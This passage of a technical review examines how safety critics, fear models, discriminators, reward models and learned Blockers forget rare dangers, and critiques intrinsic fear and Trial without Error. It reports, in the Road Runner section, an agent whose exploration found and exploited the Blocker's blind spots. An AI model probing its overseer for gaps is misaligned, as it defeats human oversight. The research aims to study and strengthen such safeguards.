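Reinforcement learning can cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning and still cause a lot. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) trained image-and-text models on a sequence of tasks and found catastrophic forgetting with reinforcement learning too. It suggests that older benchmarks may have hidden the problem, because those datasets could already have been in the models' original training data.

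The paper also tested a common safeguard, which penalises the model more the further its outputs on the current task move from those of a reference model. The penalty did not prevent forgetting, and it made new tasks harder to learn. According to the paper, change on the current task indicates forgetting only if the old and new tasks are similar enough. This suggests that the driving agent's policy could stay almost the same on ordinary roads while its response to a stationary lorry changed a great deal.

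### A safety critic with gaps in its experience

None of the experiments so far measured a danger model. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, did measure one, although what they found was a gap in its training data rather than forgetting. Their robot arm has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. A safety critic scores each possible action a in the robot's current situation z:

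Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) × ℓ(z) + γ × min( ℓ(z), max Q(z′, a′) )

Here ℓ(z) is a margin, positive while the sweets are in the bag and negative after a spill, and z′ is the next situation. With γ close to 1, the score is roughly the smallest margin the robot will reach if it takes action a and then behaves as safely as it can, so a higher score means a safer action. For example, if the margins along that path are 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, the score is about 0.2.

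A second policy, trained to do the task, proposes the robot's actions. A filter replaces each proposal with the most similar action whose safety score is at least α times the best available score, apart from a small tolerance. If the safest action scores 0.4 and α is 0.85, an action has to score at least 0.34.

In the usual method, the critic trains on the actions of a separate safety policy whose only objective is to avoid a spill. That policy may never grasp the bag. The critic's training data therefore contains few examples of the robot lifting or dragging the bag, yet the critic has to score these actions once the task policy is in control. If a lift that would cause a spill should score −0.2 but the critic gives it 0.35, the filter allows the lift.

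Nakamura and colleagues trained one critic in this way, and another on an equal mix of trajectories from the safety policy and the task policy. They then had the real robot hold the bag by its closed end and try to lift it diagonally. Without a filter, the robot always spilled the sweets. With the critic trained only on the safety policy's actions, it moved erratically and spilled them in 20% of trials. The critic trained on mixed data allowed fewer violations.

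The researchers plot only ten trajectories for each method, so 20% may mean two spills. Their more striking result, a rise in safe and successful lifts from 38% to 80%, compares their filter with one that switches abruptly between the two policies, so it does not measure the benefit of mixing.

The experiment also compared two finished critics instead of following one critic as its policy became safer. One of those critics lacked the relevant examples from the start, whereas a driving danger model starts with many crash examples and loses them later. The comparison still shows roughly how bad complete forgetting would be, because a danger model that had forgotten everything it learned from early crashes would be about as reliable as one trained only on safe driving. It doesn't measure how much a danger model actually forgets.

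### Learned rewards that forget earlier policies

Inverse reinforcement learning offers a close parallel. Its aim is to work out a reward function from demonstrations, so that a robot can learn from an expert without anyone writing down what counts as success. In the adversarial version of Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a network called a discriminator learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the current policy's. It estimates the probability that an action came from the expert as

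D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a | s) )

where π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. The function f serves as the learned reward. Training raises f for what the expert does and lowers it for what the policy does, and the policy then learns to earn more of it.

Suppose a simulated robot often falls over early in training. The discriminator lowers the reward for falling, and the policy learns to stay upright. The policy's data then no longer contains falls, and the expert's data never did, so no training example keeps the reward for falling low. Later updates to the discriminator can raise that reward as a side effect.

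In an appendix, Fu and colleagues describe the general problem that a learned reward can "forget" the signal it gave to an earlier policy. By the end of training, the reward suits only the current policy, and a new agent starting from scratch has difficulty learning from it. To reduce the effect, they added samples from the previous 20 iterations to the discriminator's training data.

The paper reports this observation from practice, without comparing training with and without the older samples. Its transfer experiments don't isolate the effect of older samples either, because both main methods used them. Only one of the methods worked, so mixing in old samples was evidently not sufficient. When the researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot and retrained it on the learned reward, their own method scored 130 and the other about −45, compared with 316 for training on the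 true reward.

A window of 20 iterations also limits how long a fall stays in the discriminator's training data. The walking robots collected 10,000 steps per policy update, so if each iteration contains one update, the limit is only about 200,000 steps.

Like a danger model, the learned reward trains on data from the policy it guides, and it guides the policy away from some of that data. But it scores resemblance to an expert, not danger, so the comparison is only an analogy.

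### Discriminators that forget earlier fakes

The best measurements of forgetting in a scorer come from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce artificial images. In a GAN, a generator makes fake images and a discriminator scores images as real or fake. The generator trains to get its fakes scored as real, so as soon as the discriminator learns to recognise one kind of fake, the generator switches to another. The old kind then disappears from the discriminator's training data, much as crashes disappear from a good driver's.

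Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, illustrate the consequence with a toy problem in which the real data forms eight clusters arranged in a circle. The generator first produced points near only one cluster. When the discriminator learned to reject them, the generator moved to the next cluster, and it continued round the circle until it returned to the first. By then, the discriminator again accepted the points it had learned to reject.

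The researchers then measured the forgetting directly. They trained a GAN on handwritten digits and saved 70,000 fakes at regular intervals as a series of datasets. They trained a fresh discriminator on these datasets in order, without showing it earlier fakes again. After each stage, they tested how many of the earlier fakes it still recognised.

Its accuracy on the previous set of fakes fell steeply as soon as it trained on the next one. Elastic weight consolidation, a method that penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier data, reduced the drop but did not eliminate it.

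This experiment comes close to the test a danger model needs, because old examples were set aside and checked again after further training. It also helps separate the possible causes of forgetting, because each new dataset contained plenty of fakes. A falling base rate therefore cannot explain the loss, so the discriminator must have overwritten what it had learned.

There are good reasons not to assume that the effect is the same size in danger models. Liang and colleagues trained the discriminator to convergence on each dataset, which they note is not typical of GAN training. Normally, the generator and discriminator take turns making small updates. The generator also changes specifically to fool the discriminator. A driving policy that avoids high danger scores benefits from the danger model's errors too, but it must also follow the road, and most of its new data is ordinary safe driving.

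*Self-Supervised GANs via Auxiliary Rotation Loss* (2018) found forgetting during GAN training. It measured how well the discriminator's internal features distinguished classes of image. In an ordinary GAN, the features got better at this and then worse, and the decline coincided with unstable training. Giving the discriminator an extra task, recognising how far an image had been rotated, prevented the decline. However, the paper measured general knowledge about images, not whether the discriminator still recognised particular old fakes.

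An earlier version of that work, *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting* (2018), gives a theoretical reason for the decline. If the generator were perfect, the best discriminator would output 0.5 for every image, which requires no useful features. The same argument applies to a danger model. If a policy never enters a danger state, a model that labels every state safe makes no errors on new data, so training does not push it to retain anything about danger.

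It is harder to establish that a discriminator's forgetting causes the generator to return to old fakes. *On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) argues that a forgetful discriminator can direct the generator back to a region it has already visited. Experiments by Liang and colleagues support this. On the eight clusters, an ordinary GAN scored 2.8 on a measure of quality and variety, compared with about 7.9 for real data. It scored up to 7.7 when elastic weight consolidation protected the discriminator from forgetting.

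But other changes to the discriminator also helped. A penalty on large weights, which preserves no memory of old fakes, raised the score to 6.0, and a standard method for stabilising the discriminator raised it to 6.8. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from steadier training. The results make it plausible that protecting a scorer's memory prevents relapses, but they don't isolate memory as the cause.

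### Reward models and safety classifiers since 2025

Since these GAN experiments, the same question has come up for the reward models used to train chatbots. A reward model predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Developers often collect new preferences on the latest chatbot's answers and retrain the reward model, so the newest data no longer includes bad habits the chatbot has dropped. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared three ways of handling this over four rounds: training on only the newest preferences, on all preferences collected so far, or on a sample from every round, with the total amount of data held constant.

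Training the reward model on preferences from every round worked best by a wide margin, as judged by a much larger model used in place of human raters. Part of the advantage may come from quantity, because by the fourth round this reward model had four times as much data as one trained only on the newest preferences. Every reward model started again from the same base, so the experiment doesn't test overwriting. It measures how much leaving out old data harms the chatbot's performance, not how much it harms the reward model's accuracy on old examples.

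Developers of other reward models treat overwriting as a known risk. *HPSv3++* (2026), which extends a reward model for generated images to newer image generators, restricts the direction of weight changes to preserve what the model learned from older generators. Like the separate buffer of Ju and colleagues, this restriction is meant to prevent forgetting and does not measure how much occurs.

Safety classifiers, which flag harmful requests to chatbots, are danger models in a broad sense, and the available measurements are fairly reassuring. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested ten new attacks separately, each time starting from the same small trained classifier and updating it on about 50 examples of one attack. On 954 ordinary prompts, the classifier's F1 score, which reflects both missed harmful prompts and false alarms, stayed between 85% and 86%. But every new example was harmful, so the updates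 pushed the classifier towards raising alarms, whereas training on a safe agent's data pushes a danger model away from raising them. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) warns that continual updates make such classifiers worse at detecting older categories of harm, but it cites earlier work for this as a known problem. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), a classifier in commercial use still performed well on the earliest threats after six rounds of updates. Each round retrained the original base model on all the data retained so far, so old examples stayed in the training set and no round started from weights changed by an earlier one.

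## Intrinsic fear: a danger model that penalises the agent

Lipton and colleagues designed intrinsic fear for agents that forget. The method corrects the agent earlier but does not stop it from forgetting. In Adventure Seeker, an ordinary agent that has forgotten about the edge of the hill gets no correction until it falls off. With intrinsic fear, a second network has learned that the last stretch before the edge tends to lead to a fall, so each step into that stretch carries a penalty. The agent can then relearn to turn round while it is still on the hill.

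The network that estimates Q can therefore keep forgetting without causing harm, as long as the second network, the fear model, does not forget too.

### The algorithm

The fear model has the same design as the Q-network except for its output, which is a single score F(s) between 0 and 1. In the two toy games, each network had one hidden layer of 128 units. The algorithm keeps an ordinary replay buffer, a danger buffer and a safe buffer, and goes through four operations at every step:

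1. The agent acts, usually by taking the action with the highest Q-value, and adds the step to the replay buffer.
2. A detector checks whether the new state is a catastrophe. If it is, the algorithm looks back over the episode, puts the last k states in the danger buffer and puts all earlier ones in the safe buffer. The number k is called the fear radius.
3. The Q-network trains on a random batch from the replay buffer, and the fear model's scores lower its targets.
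4. The fear model trains on a batch that comes half from the danger buffer, with the label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with the label 0.

If a car crashes on step 200 and the radius is 5, the danger buffer gains 5 states and the safe buffer gains 195. If the episode is shorter than the radius, all its states count as dangerous.

The even split of each batch in the fourth operation corrects for the falling base rate by keeping the prior odds at 1 to 1. The state in the earlier example, with its likelihood ratio of 1,485, would therefore keep a score of 0.9993 no matter how rarely the agent meets danger.

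Lipton and colleagues describe F as the probability of a catastrophe within a few steps, but training on balanced batches inflates F. A state equally common in both buffers gets a score of 0.5, even if only one such state in 166 leads to a catastrophe. A designer who sets the penalty as if F were a true probability will get a more cautious agent than intended.

### One update with a fear factor of 40

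Intrinsic fear subtracts a penalty from the target of the Q-learning update:

target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ × F(s′)

Here s′ is the next state and λ is the fear factor, which sets the size of the penalty. The paper leaves the discount factor out of this formula. If s′ is a catastrophe, the target is r − λ.

For Adventure Seeker, λ was 40. Suppose the player stands at position 0.97 and moves right, which earns a reward of 0.97. The best action in the next state has an estimated value of 60, and the fear model gives that state a score of 0.5. The target is then

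0.97 + 60 − 40 × 0.5 = 40.97

Without the fear penalty, the target for moving right would have been 60.97. If the current estimate for moving right is 58, ordinary Q-learning would raise it, whereas intrinsic fear lowers it. If moving left leads to a state with the same value but a fear score of only 0.1, the target for moving left is 56.97. That is 16 higher than the target for moving right, so training favours turning back.

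The reward for a step in this game is never more than 1, so a penalty of 20 cancels the reward from at least 20 steps. False alarms can therefore reduce the reward sharply. At position 0.9, a fear score of only 0.0225 would cancel the reward for standing there.

The penalty applies to the state an action leads to, so the agent can learn which action to avoid even though the fear model scores only states. But the method requires danger to build up over several steps. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that it might fail where a single action, taken from any state, is likely to cause a catastrophe.

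### How early the warning must come

The right fear radius depends on how quickly an agent can move away from danger. A radius of 5 is enough in Adventure Seeker, where a player at position 0.98 who turns left has only about a 1 in 740 chance of falling on the next step, because the random noise would have to be at least three standard deviations to the right.

In Cart-Pole, the agent needs earlier warning. With a short radius, the agent survived for millions of steps with a few hundred catastrophes in some runs, but failed in others. Lipton and colleagues compared the fear models' outputs and found that in the unsuccessful runs the score exceeded 0.5 for precisely the five moves before a catastrophe, when the agent could no longer save the pole. In the more successful runs, the model often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5.

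They therefore lengthened the radius to 20. A longer radius puts similar states in both buffers, since a slightly tilted pole sometimes falls within 20 moves and sometimes recovers. The fear model then gives such states intermediate scores, so the penalty rises gradually as the pole tips. The researchers suspect that this gradual signal is why the longer radius helped. The explanation is plausible, but they based it on inspecting a few runs, and they chose the new radius after seeing results on the same game.

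A radius of 20 caused a different problem early in training, when every Cart-Pole episode lasted fewer than 20 steps. All states went into the danger buffer and none into the safe buffer, so the fear model learned to classify every state as dangerous. A uniform penalty doesn't help the agent tell safer states from more dangerous ones, and it can also make it better to fail early. Each step in Cart-Pole earns 1, so with a penalty of 2 on every step, the total would be −10 after 10 steps and −20 after 20, and the agent would do best to drop the pole immediately.

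Lipton and colleagues solved this by phasing in the fear factor. At step t, its value is

λ(t) = min( λ, λ × t / T )

where T is the length of the phase-in. For Cart-Pole, T was a million steps, so after 50,000 steps the penalty had 5% of its full strength. The agent could use this period to learn to survive for more than 20 steps, which gave the fear model some safe examples. For Adventure Seeker, T was only 1,000.

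The published pseudocode does not quite match this description. It applies the growing factor only to the target for the catastrophe itself and uses the full λ for all other steps. An agent trained that way would at first face the full penalty for entering supposed danger states but almost no penalty for the catastrophe. The description in the text makes more sense and is probably closer to what the researchers ran.

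Phasing in the penalty also leaves the early labels in place. In the first episodes, the agent could not yet keep the pole up, so states with an upright, well-balanced pole went into the danger buffer permanently. Safe examples of balanced poles should eventually outnumber them, but until then the fear model will penalise states that a competent agent should seek.

### Results on five games

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs of the game and, unlike the ordinary agents, did not fall again. In Cart-Pole, agents with intrinsic fear also did far better than otherwise identical agents without it. Both results are averages over five training runs.

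Showing the Q-network more catastrophes did not help, so the benefit probably came from extending the penalty to the states before them. However, Lipton and colleagues did not test the parts of their method separately. They could have trained a fear model on recent data alone to see whether the danger buffer was necessary, and another on batches with the natural share of danger to see whether the even split was.

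The three Atari games were Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway. Each lost life counted as a catastrophe, and the experiments used a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. The Seaquest results are averages over three runs. Agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward in all three games.

In Seaquest, where the player shoots fish and must surface for oxygen, agents trained with intrinsic fear had about the same catastrophe rate as ordinary agents. They seemed to have fewer catastrophes early on, then accepted more deaths in return for more points. This is a reasonable response to the incentives, because a fear factor of 0.5 over five danger states adds up to a penalty of at most 2.5 for a death, plus another 0.5 if the game ends. If a risky manoeuvre earns more than that, the agent does better to attempt it.

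The gains in Asteroids and Freeway were larger. In Freeway, the agent guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only when it reaches the other side. An ordinary agent exploring at random earned nothing in a few thousand episodes, while an agent with the fear penalty improved rapidly. This is good evidence that penalties for near-collisions can guide exploration when rewards are rare, but not evidence about forgetting, because an agent that has never crossed the road hasn't yet learned a successful policy that it could forget.

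A later driving system fixes the problem seen in Seaquest. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) also subtract λF from the value of the next state, but when a safety violation occurs, they replace the whole target with a large negative number, −c*. They choose c* so that any path leading to a violation within a fixed number of steps is worth less than any path that stays safe, though reward can still outweigh the penalty for a near miss.

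### What the penalty can cost

Subtracting a penalty changes the task, so the best policy for the new task may not be the best for the original one. Theorem 1 of Lipton and colleagues bounds the resulting loss in return. A policy's return, η, is its average reward per step, or a rescaled discounted sum of rewards when there is a discount factor. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so η does too.

Let π* be an optimal policy for the original task, and let π̃ be an optimal policy once the fear penalty is in place. If π* spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, then

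η(π̃) ≥ η(π*) − λε

The proof takes three steps. Write η_F for a policy's return after the penalties.

First, π* incurs a penalty of at most λ on at most a fraction ε of its steps, so η_F(π*) ≥ η(π*) − λε. Second, π̃ is optimal for the penalised task, so η_F(π̃) ≥ η_F(π*). Third, penalties can only lower a return, so η(π̃) ≥ η_F(π̃). Chaining the three inequalities gives the theorem.

With the Adventure Seeker setting of λ = 40 and an ε of 0.01, the permitted loss, λε, is 0.4. If the best policy averages 0.9 per step, the theorem guarantees only 0.5, which a player could earn by staying halfway up the hill. At ε = 0.025, the permitted loss is 1, the largest loss possible, so the theorem guarantees nothing. If a careful driver on a two-lane road spent half the trip in danger states, λε would be 20.

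The bound is much tighter for small penalties. With a fear factor of 0.5 and the same ε of 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005. But a penalty that small may not deter the agent, as Seaquest showed.

The same inequalities also give a modest safety result. Suppose F is exactly 1 in the danger zone and 0 outside it, and let ε* be the fraction of time that π* spends there. If π̃ spends a fraction ε̃ in the zone, then

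η(π̃) − λε̃ ≥ η(π*) − λε*

Since η(π̃) cannot exceed η(π*), ε̃ cannot exceed ε*. The best policy under the penalty therefore enters danger no more often than the best policy without it. This holds only for optimal policies and a perfect fear model. An agent partway through training may have neither, and the theorem does not limit how often it will crash.

### What the theory allows for a fallible fear model

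Theorem 2 concerns a fear model that makes mistakes. It compares an agent that plans with the learned fear model to one that plans with a perfect one, and bounds the average return lost through the difference. If both agents use the same discount factor, the bound has the form

loss ≤ constant × λ × ( VC + log(1/δ) ) / N

with probability at least 1 − δ. N is the number of labelled states the fear model learned from. VC stands for the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. A single threshold on a line has a VC dimension of 1, and a safe interval with danger on both sides has a VC dimension of 2.

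The formula correctly implies that the loss vanishes as the number of examples grows, but the constant is large. The proof bounds the share of visited states that the fear model gets wrong by

3,200 × ( VC + log(1/δ) ) / N

Adventure Seeker has danger at both ends of the hill, so a safe interval is about the simplest fear model that could work. An interval has a VC dimension of 2, so with δ = 0.05 the expression in brackets is about 5. The bound on the error rate then drops below 100% only when N exceeds 16,000 labelled states. The bound on lost return is λ times larger, so with λ = 40 it takes more than 640,000 labelled states to bring it below 1, the most an agent could lose.

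With 1,000 labelled states, the bound would be 640. The agents that learned never to fall did so after at most 14 falls, which provide about 70 danger states at a radius of 5. For a more flexible model with a VC dimension of 100, the bound becomes informative only after about 13 million labelled states. The theorem therefore doesn't usefully explain why the method succeeds in this game.

Lipton and colleagues also let the agent plan with a smaller discount factor than the true one, which makes errors in the fear model matter less. This adds a term to the bound:

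( γ − γ_plan ) / ( 1 − γ_plan )

If the true discount factor is 0.99 and the agent plans with 0.95, the effect of fear-model errors shrinks to a fifth, but the extra term is 0.8, which alone is most of the largest possible loss.

The assumptions are demanding too. The examples must be independent samples of the states that the final policy visits, but the fear model trains on neighbouring states from old episodes, half of them dangerous. Some model in the family must also be able to label every state correctly. The Cart-Pole setting conflicts with this, because the researchers deliberately chose a radius that puts similar states in both buffers. When labels conflict, the excess error typically shrinks with 1/√N instead of 1/N. With a million examples, 1/√N is a thousand times larger.

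The proof of Theorem 2 also has a gap. The theorem uses the single fear model with the fewest errors on its training data, but takes its 1/N rate from Steve Hanneke's *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015), which proves that rate for a majority vote of many classifiers. *Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024) notes that a single classifier chosen this way provably cannot achieve the optimal bound on average error.

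The gap does not overturn the theorem's main conclusion, because the standard bound for a single classifier is worse only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of N. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) proves that a majority vote of three classifiers, each trained on a separate third of the data, achieves the optimal rate. A designer could close the gap by using three fear models in the same way, though the theorem's other assumptions would still have to hold.

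### The extra term for a changing policy

An appendix to the paper deals with a problem that comes closer to the subject of forgetting. The fear model learns from states that the previous policy visited, but its errors matter on states that the next policy visits. Let ω_old and ω_new be the shares of time that the two policies spend in each state. Since the fear model's error in any state is at most 1,

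error under new policy ≤ error under old policy + Σ | ω_new(s) − ω_old(s) |

For continuous states, an integral replaces the sum. The bound on lost return gains a corresponding term proportional to λ and to the difference between the two distributions.

Lipton and colleagues expect this difference to shrink as the fear model improves and successive policies become more alike. But even a small difference can add a large term to the bound. If the new policy spends 2% of its time in states that the old policy never visited, it must spend 2% less time elsewhere, so the sum is 0.04. With λ = 40, the extra term is 1.6, which makes the bound uninformative again.

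A relapse produces a much larger difference. When an Adventure Seeker agent switches from turning round at 0.9 to always moving right, it enters states that its recent data hardly covers, so the guarantee is weakest when the agent most needs an accurate warning.

### Whether the fear model itself forgets

Lipton and colleagues state that the fear model never forgets danger states, because the algorithm keeps every danger example and draws half of each training batch from them. This design is sensible, but neither theorem proves the claim. Theorem 1 assumes a perfect fear model. Theorem 2 concerns how much a model learns from a fixed number of samples and does not cover whether further training might undo that learning. In an earlier version of the paper, they make the more careful claim that the agent is protected as long as the fear model does not forget.

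The design counters all three causes of fading described earlier. The danger buffer never evicts its contents, and the even split holds the base rate constant and greatly reduces interference. In the earlier numerical example, one danger example could cancel four or five safe updates, so in an even mixture the danger examples easily outweigh the safe ones.

According to the text, the algorithm adds states to the safe buffer only when an episode ends in a catastrophe. Once an Adventure Seeker agent stops falling, both buffers stop changing, and the fear model keeps training on the same examples. It has little opportunity to forget them, but it learns nothing about any new situations the improved agent encounters.

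In the final version's pseudocode, however, the algorithm also adds safe states during ordinary steps. The safe half of each batch then changes with the current policy, so scores can fall even though every danger example remains. Suppose approaches to a stationary lorry make up 20% of the danger examples and 1% of the safe ones. The odds of danger are 20 to 1, and the score is about 0.95. If the car becomes good at braking and these approaches grow to 20% of the safe examples, the score falls to 0.5.

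This lower score is reasonable while the car brakes well, but too low if the policy later forgets how to brake. Lipton and colleagues note that danger depends on the policy, and that their fear model learns from many policies over the whole of training. Its score is therefore a kind of historical average, which may be too high for a skilled agent and too low for one that has just relapsed.

Labelling mistakes can also persist. Suppose a car brakes just in time behind a lorry and hits a post 100 steps later. The algorithm puts the approach to the lorry in the safe buffer, where it stays, because no crash followed within the fear radius. Rare dangers are also seldom sampled. If only one danger example in a thousand involves a cyclist, a batch of 32 has less than a 2% chance of including one. The fear model could therefore still forget the danger to cyclists while remaining reliable about lorries.

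None of the reported experiments tracked how a fear model scored old danger states over time. The Adventure Seeker agents provide the best indirect evidence, because they stayed safe after they stopped producing falls. But their fear model only had to remember the two ends of a line, so the result does not show how a larger model would handle many kinds of accident.

The system of Hu and colleagues approaches the problem differently. Several networks predict the next state and the chance of a safety violation, and the fear score combines that predicted cost with the networks' uncertainty:

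F = β × predicted cost + (1 − β) × uncertainty

If β is 0.5, a predicted cost that has fallen to 0.02 and an uncertainty of 0.6 still give a score of 0.31. In principle, an agent that returns to a long-abandoned danger could therefore get a warning just because the situation has become unfamiliar.

It is doubtful that this would work well. The system measures uncertainty by averaging the networks' estimates of their own prediction errors, not by how much the networks disagree, which is the more usual sign of unfamiliarity. The networks could all be wrong while estimating low error. They also train on the ordinary replay buffer, where violations become rarer as the driving improves.

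The fear factor, λ, may add to the problem. In this system, λ is a multiplier that enforces a limit on average fear. Under the usual rule for adjusting such multipliers, λ falls whenever average fear is below the limit. A fear model whose scores had faded would then weaken the penalty by lowering both F and λ.

### Detecting catastrophes and having enough of them

Lipton and colleagues suggest an impact sensor as the catastrophe detector in a self-driving car, and in the Atari games the detector is the loss of a life. Many harms produce no such signal. If a car forces a cyclist off the road without touching the bicycle, an impact sensor will not register it, and the seconds beforehand may be stored in the safe buffer.

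The method also needs real catastrophes to learn from. The danger buffer starts empty, so the agent has no learned protection until its first accident, and each new kind of accident must happen at least once before the fear model can learn to predict it. Fourteen falls in a simulated game are harmless, but even the good Cart-Pole runs had a few hundred catastrophes, and that many would be intolerable for cars on public roads.

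In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) object to methods that must sample dangerous states, because sampling them may damage a robot. They instead show the agent a few short image sequences of a danger, much as a parent might warn a child. A network with a separate memory compares the agent's current view with the stored sequences, and the agent receives a penalty that depends on how similar they are.

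The researchers tested the method in Miniworld Sidewalk, a simulated street scene in which a fatal mistake ends the episode without a negative reward. The agent learned to avoid these mistakes and could solve the task. Changing the threshold at which the fear response begins produced a range of behaviours that the researchers compare to anxiety disorders, so the method still needs careful tuning.

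A danger model also benefits from supplied examples because they do not disappear when the agent becomes safe. But someone has to know about a danger to demonstrate it, whereas intrinsic fear can learn from an accident nobody foresaw, provided the detector recognises it.

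## Human blockers and the classifiers trained to replace them

Intrinsic fear learns from accidents, so some have to happen first. A person can teach the agent the same lesson without the damage by stopping it just before each accident. *Trial without Error* presents a training scheme based on this idea. The scheme bans catastrophic actions from the start of training, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, but allows lesser mistakes, such as driving too slowly.

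### From human decisions to a Blocker

When the agent proposes an action a in state s, a human checks it before it reaches the environment. If the human judges the action catastrophic, they send a safe action a* instead, and the agent receives a penalty r* in place of the reward for that step. The system stores each pair (s, a) with a label for whether the human blocked the action.

The researchers applied this scheme to three Atari games. After about four and a half hours of play, slowed so a person could keep up, they paused each game and trained a Blocker on the stored labels. The Blocker was a small image-recognition network that scored each proposed action from 0 to 1. For the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, it replaced the human and blocked every action that scored above a threshold.

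The researchers chose the threshold to avoid false negatives. A designer can start with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raise it until the agent can learn the task.

The Blocker handled rejected actions by a fixed rule in each game and did not learn which safe action to substitute. In Pong it always sent "up", away from the forbidden zone. In Space Invaders, where the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers, it removed "fire" from whatever action the agent had proposed. In Road Runner the agent had to keep choosing until the Blocker accepted an action. So that one was always available, the Blocker never rejected the action with the lowest danger score, so if every action was dangerous, the agent still took one of them.

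In all three games, the overseer could prevent the chosen catastrophes at the last moment, and so needed only to recognise imminent danger, with no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong would not qualify as such a catastrophe, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier.

### Why permanent blocking protects a forgetful agent

The Blocker judges each action when the agent proposes it, so the protection is the same whether the agent is exploring at random or has forgotten an old lesson. When the Pong agent relapsed, the Blocker stopped each forbidden move it proposed and penalized it, which reminded the agent of the danger without a catastrophe. The 2018 version of *Trial without Error* says that the scheme avoids the cycle of forgetting because the Blocker stays fixed while the agent continues to learn.

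The remaining risk is a product of two rates:

catastrophes per episode = attempts per episode × share of attempts that the Blocker misses

At the Pong agent's rate of 0.012 attempts per episode, a Blocker that misses 1% of attempts would let through about one catastrophe every 8,300 episodes. But if a missed action earns a reward, the agent will learn to repeat it, and attempts and catastrophes will both become more frequent.

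### Results in three games

Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. When a human and then the Blocker oversaw them, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. Judging by its rate of attempts, a Pong agent that trains for 16 million frames tries roughly 1,200 forbidden moves under the Blocker. If those attempts were independent, zero catastrophes would suggest that the Blocker misses fewer than about one in 400.

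The Pong Blocker also worked on agents that had played no part in its training. It stopped all of them, including a Double DQN agent, which uses a variant of Q-learning, and an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. This is good evidence that a Blocker can work on new agents when the danger is as simple as the paddle being near the bottom of the screen.

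Road Runner was harder. The player flees from a coyote, and the researchers counted any life lost on the first level as a catastrophe. The final Blocker cut deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, but did not eliminate them.

An earlier Road Runner Blocker had failed late in training. Deaths were rare until, after 16 million frames, the agent reached states that looked unlike those in the Blocker's training set and discovered that dying there earned extra points. The death rate then climbed almost to that of an agent without oversight. Because the game rewarded some deaths, the agent's ordinary exploration was in effect a search for the Blocker's mistakes.

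The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. The correction added no new frames, so faulty labels were probably a large part of the problem, which the researchers had attributed to the unfamiliar appearance of the new states. The retrained network may also have generalised better by chance.

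### What needless blocks cost

A low threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms, which can do harm. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) studied critics, language models that predict whether another model's attempt at a task is about to fail. One critic had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that 94% of the time it would rate a random failing attempt as more likely to fail than a random successful one. Letting it intervene lowered one model's success rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed another's.

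The explanation is that an intervention can rescue a failing attempt or disrupt a successful one:

change in success rate = failing share × share rescued − succeeding share × share disrupted

Suppose interventions rescue 30% of failing attempts and disrupt 10% of successful ones. The success rate of an agent that fails 70% of the time then rises by 21 − 3 = 18 points, while that of an agent that fails 10% of the time falls by 9 − 3 = 6 points. The measured results follow this pattern. Intervention did not help on tasks that the models usually completed, but it raised success by 2.8 points on ALFWorld, a benchmark on which they often failed. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a 50-task pilot before turning on such a critic.

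A designer may accept some failed tasks to prevent one catastrophe. But as an agent becomes safer, the Blocker has fewer dangerous actions to block but just as many harmless ones it could block by mistake, so the pressure to raise its blocking threshold grows.

### How much human time a Blocker needs

*Trial without Error* gives a simple formula for the cost of the oversight phase. If the human takes t seconds on average to judge one observation and must judge N_all of them, the total time is t × N_all. Most observations are safe, however, and the Blocker needs a certain number of catastrophic ones, N. If ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic example, then N_all = ρ × N, and the total time is

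C = t × ρ × N

In Pong, the human took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 catastrophic examples were enough:

0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

Now suppose that the agent had already learned to avoid the zone in a similar game. The Blocker would need the same 120 examples, but ρ would be about 100,000:

0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 seconds, or about 110 days

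That is 110 days without a break, or 333 working days of eight hours. The danger and the Blocker are the same as before, so the six-hundredfold increase comes entirely from the agent's success at avoiding the zone. The formula therefore measures how much avoidance reduces the supply of labels. A faster overseer would not solve the problem. Even at a tenth of a second per observation, which the researchers consider a lower limit for people, the work would take two weeks.

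Labelled examples of catastrophes can be scarce even while the human is still watching. In Space Invaders, the agent starts at the left of the screen. After the human had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it could shoot without a penalty. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers, so the human could not label shots at them. The researchers estimated that collecting those examples would take 70 hours of labelling, so they started some episodes with the agent at the centre or the right instead.

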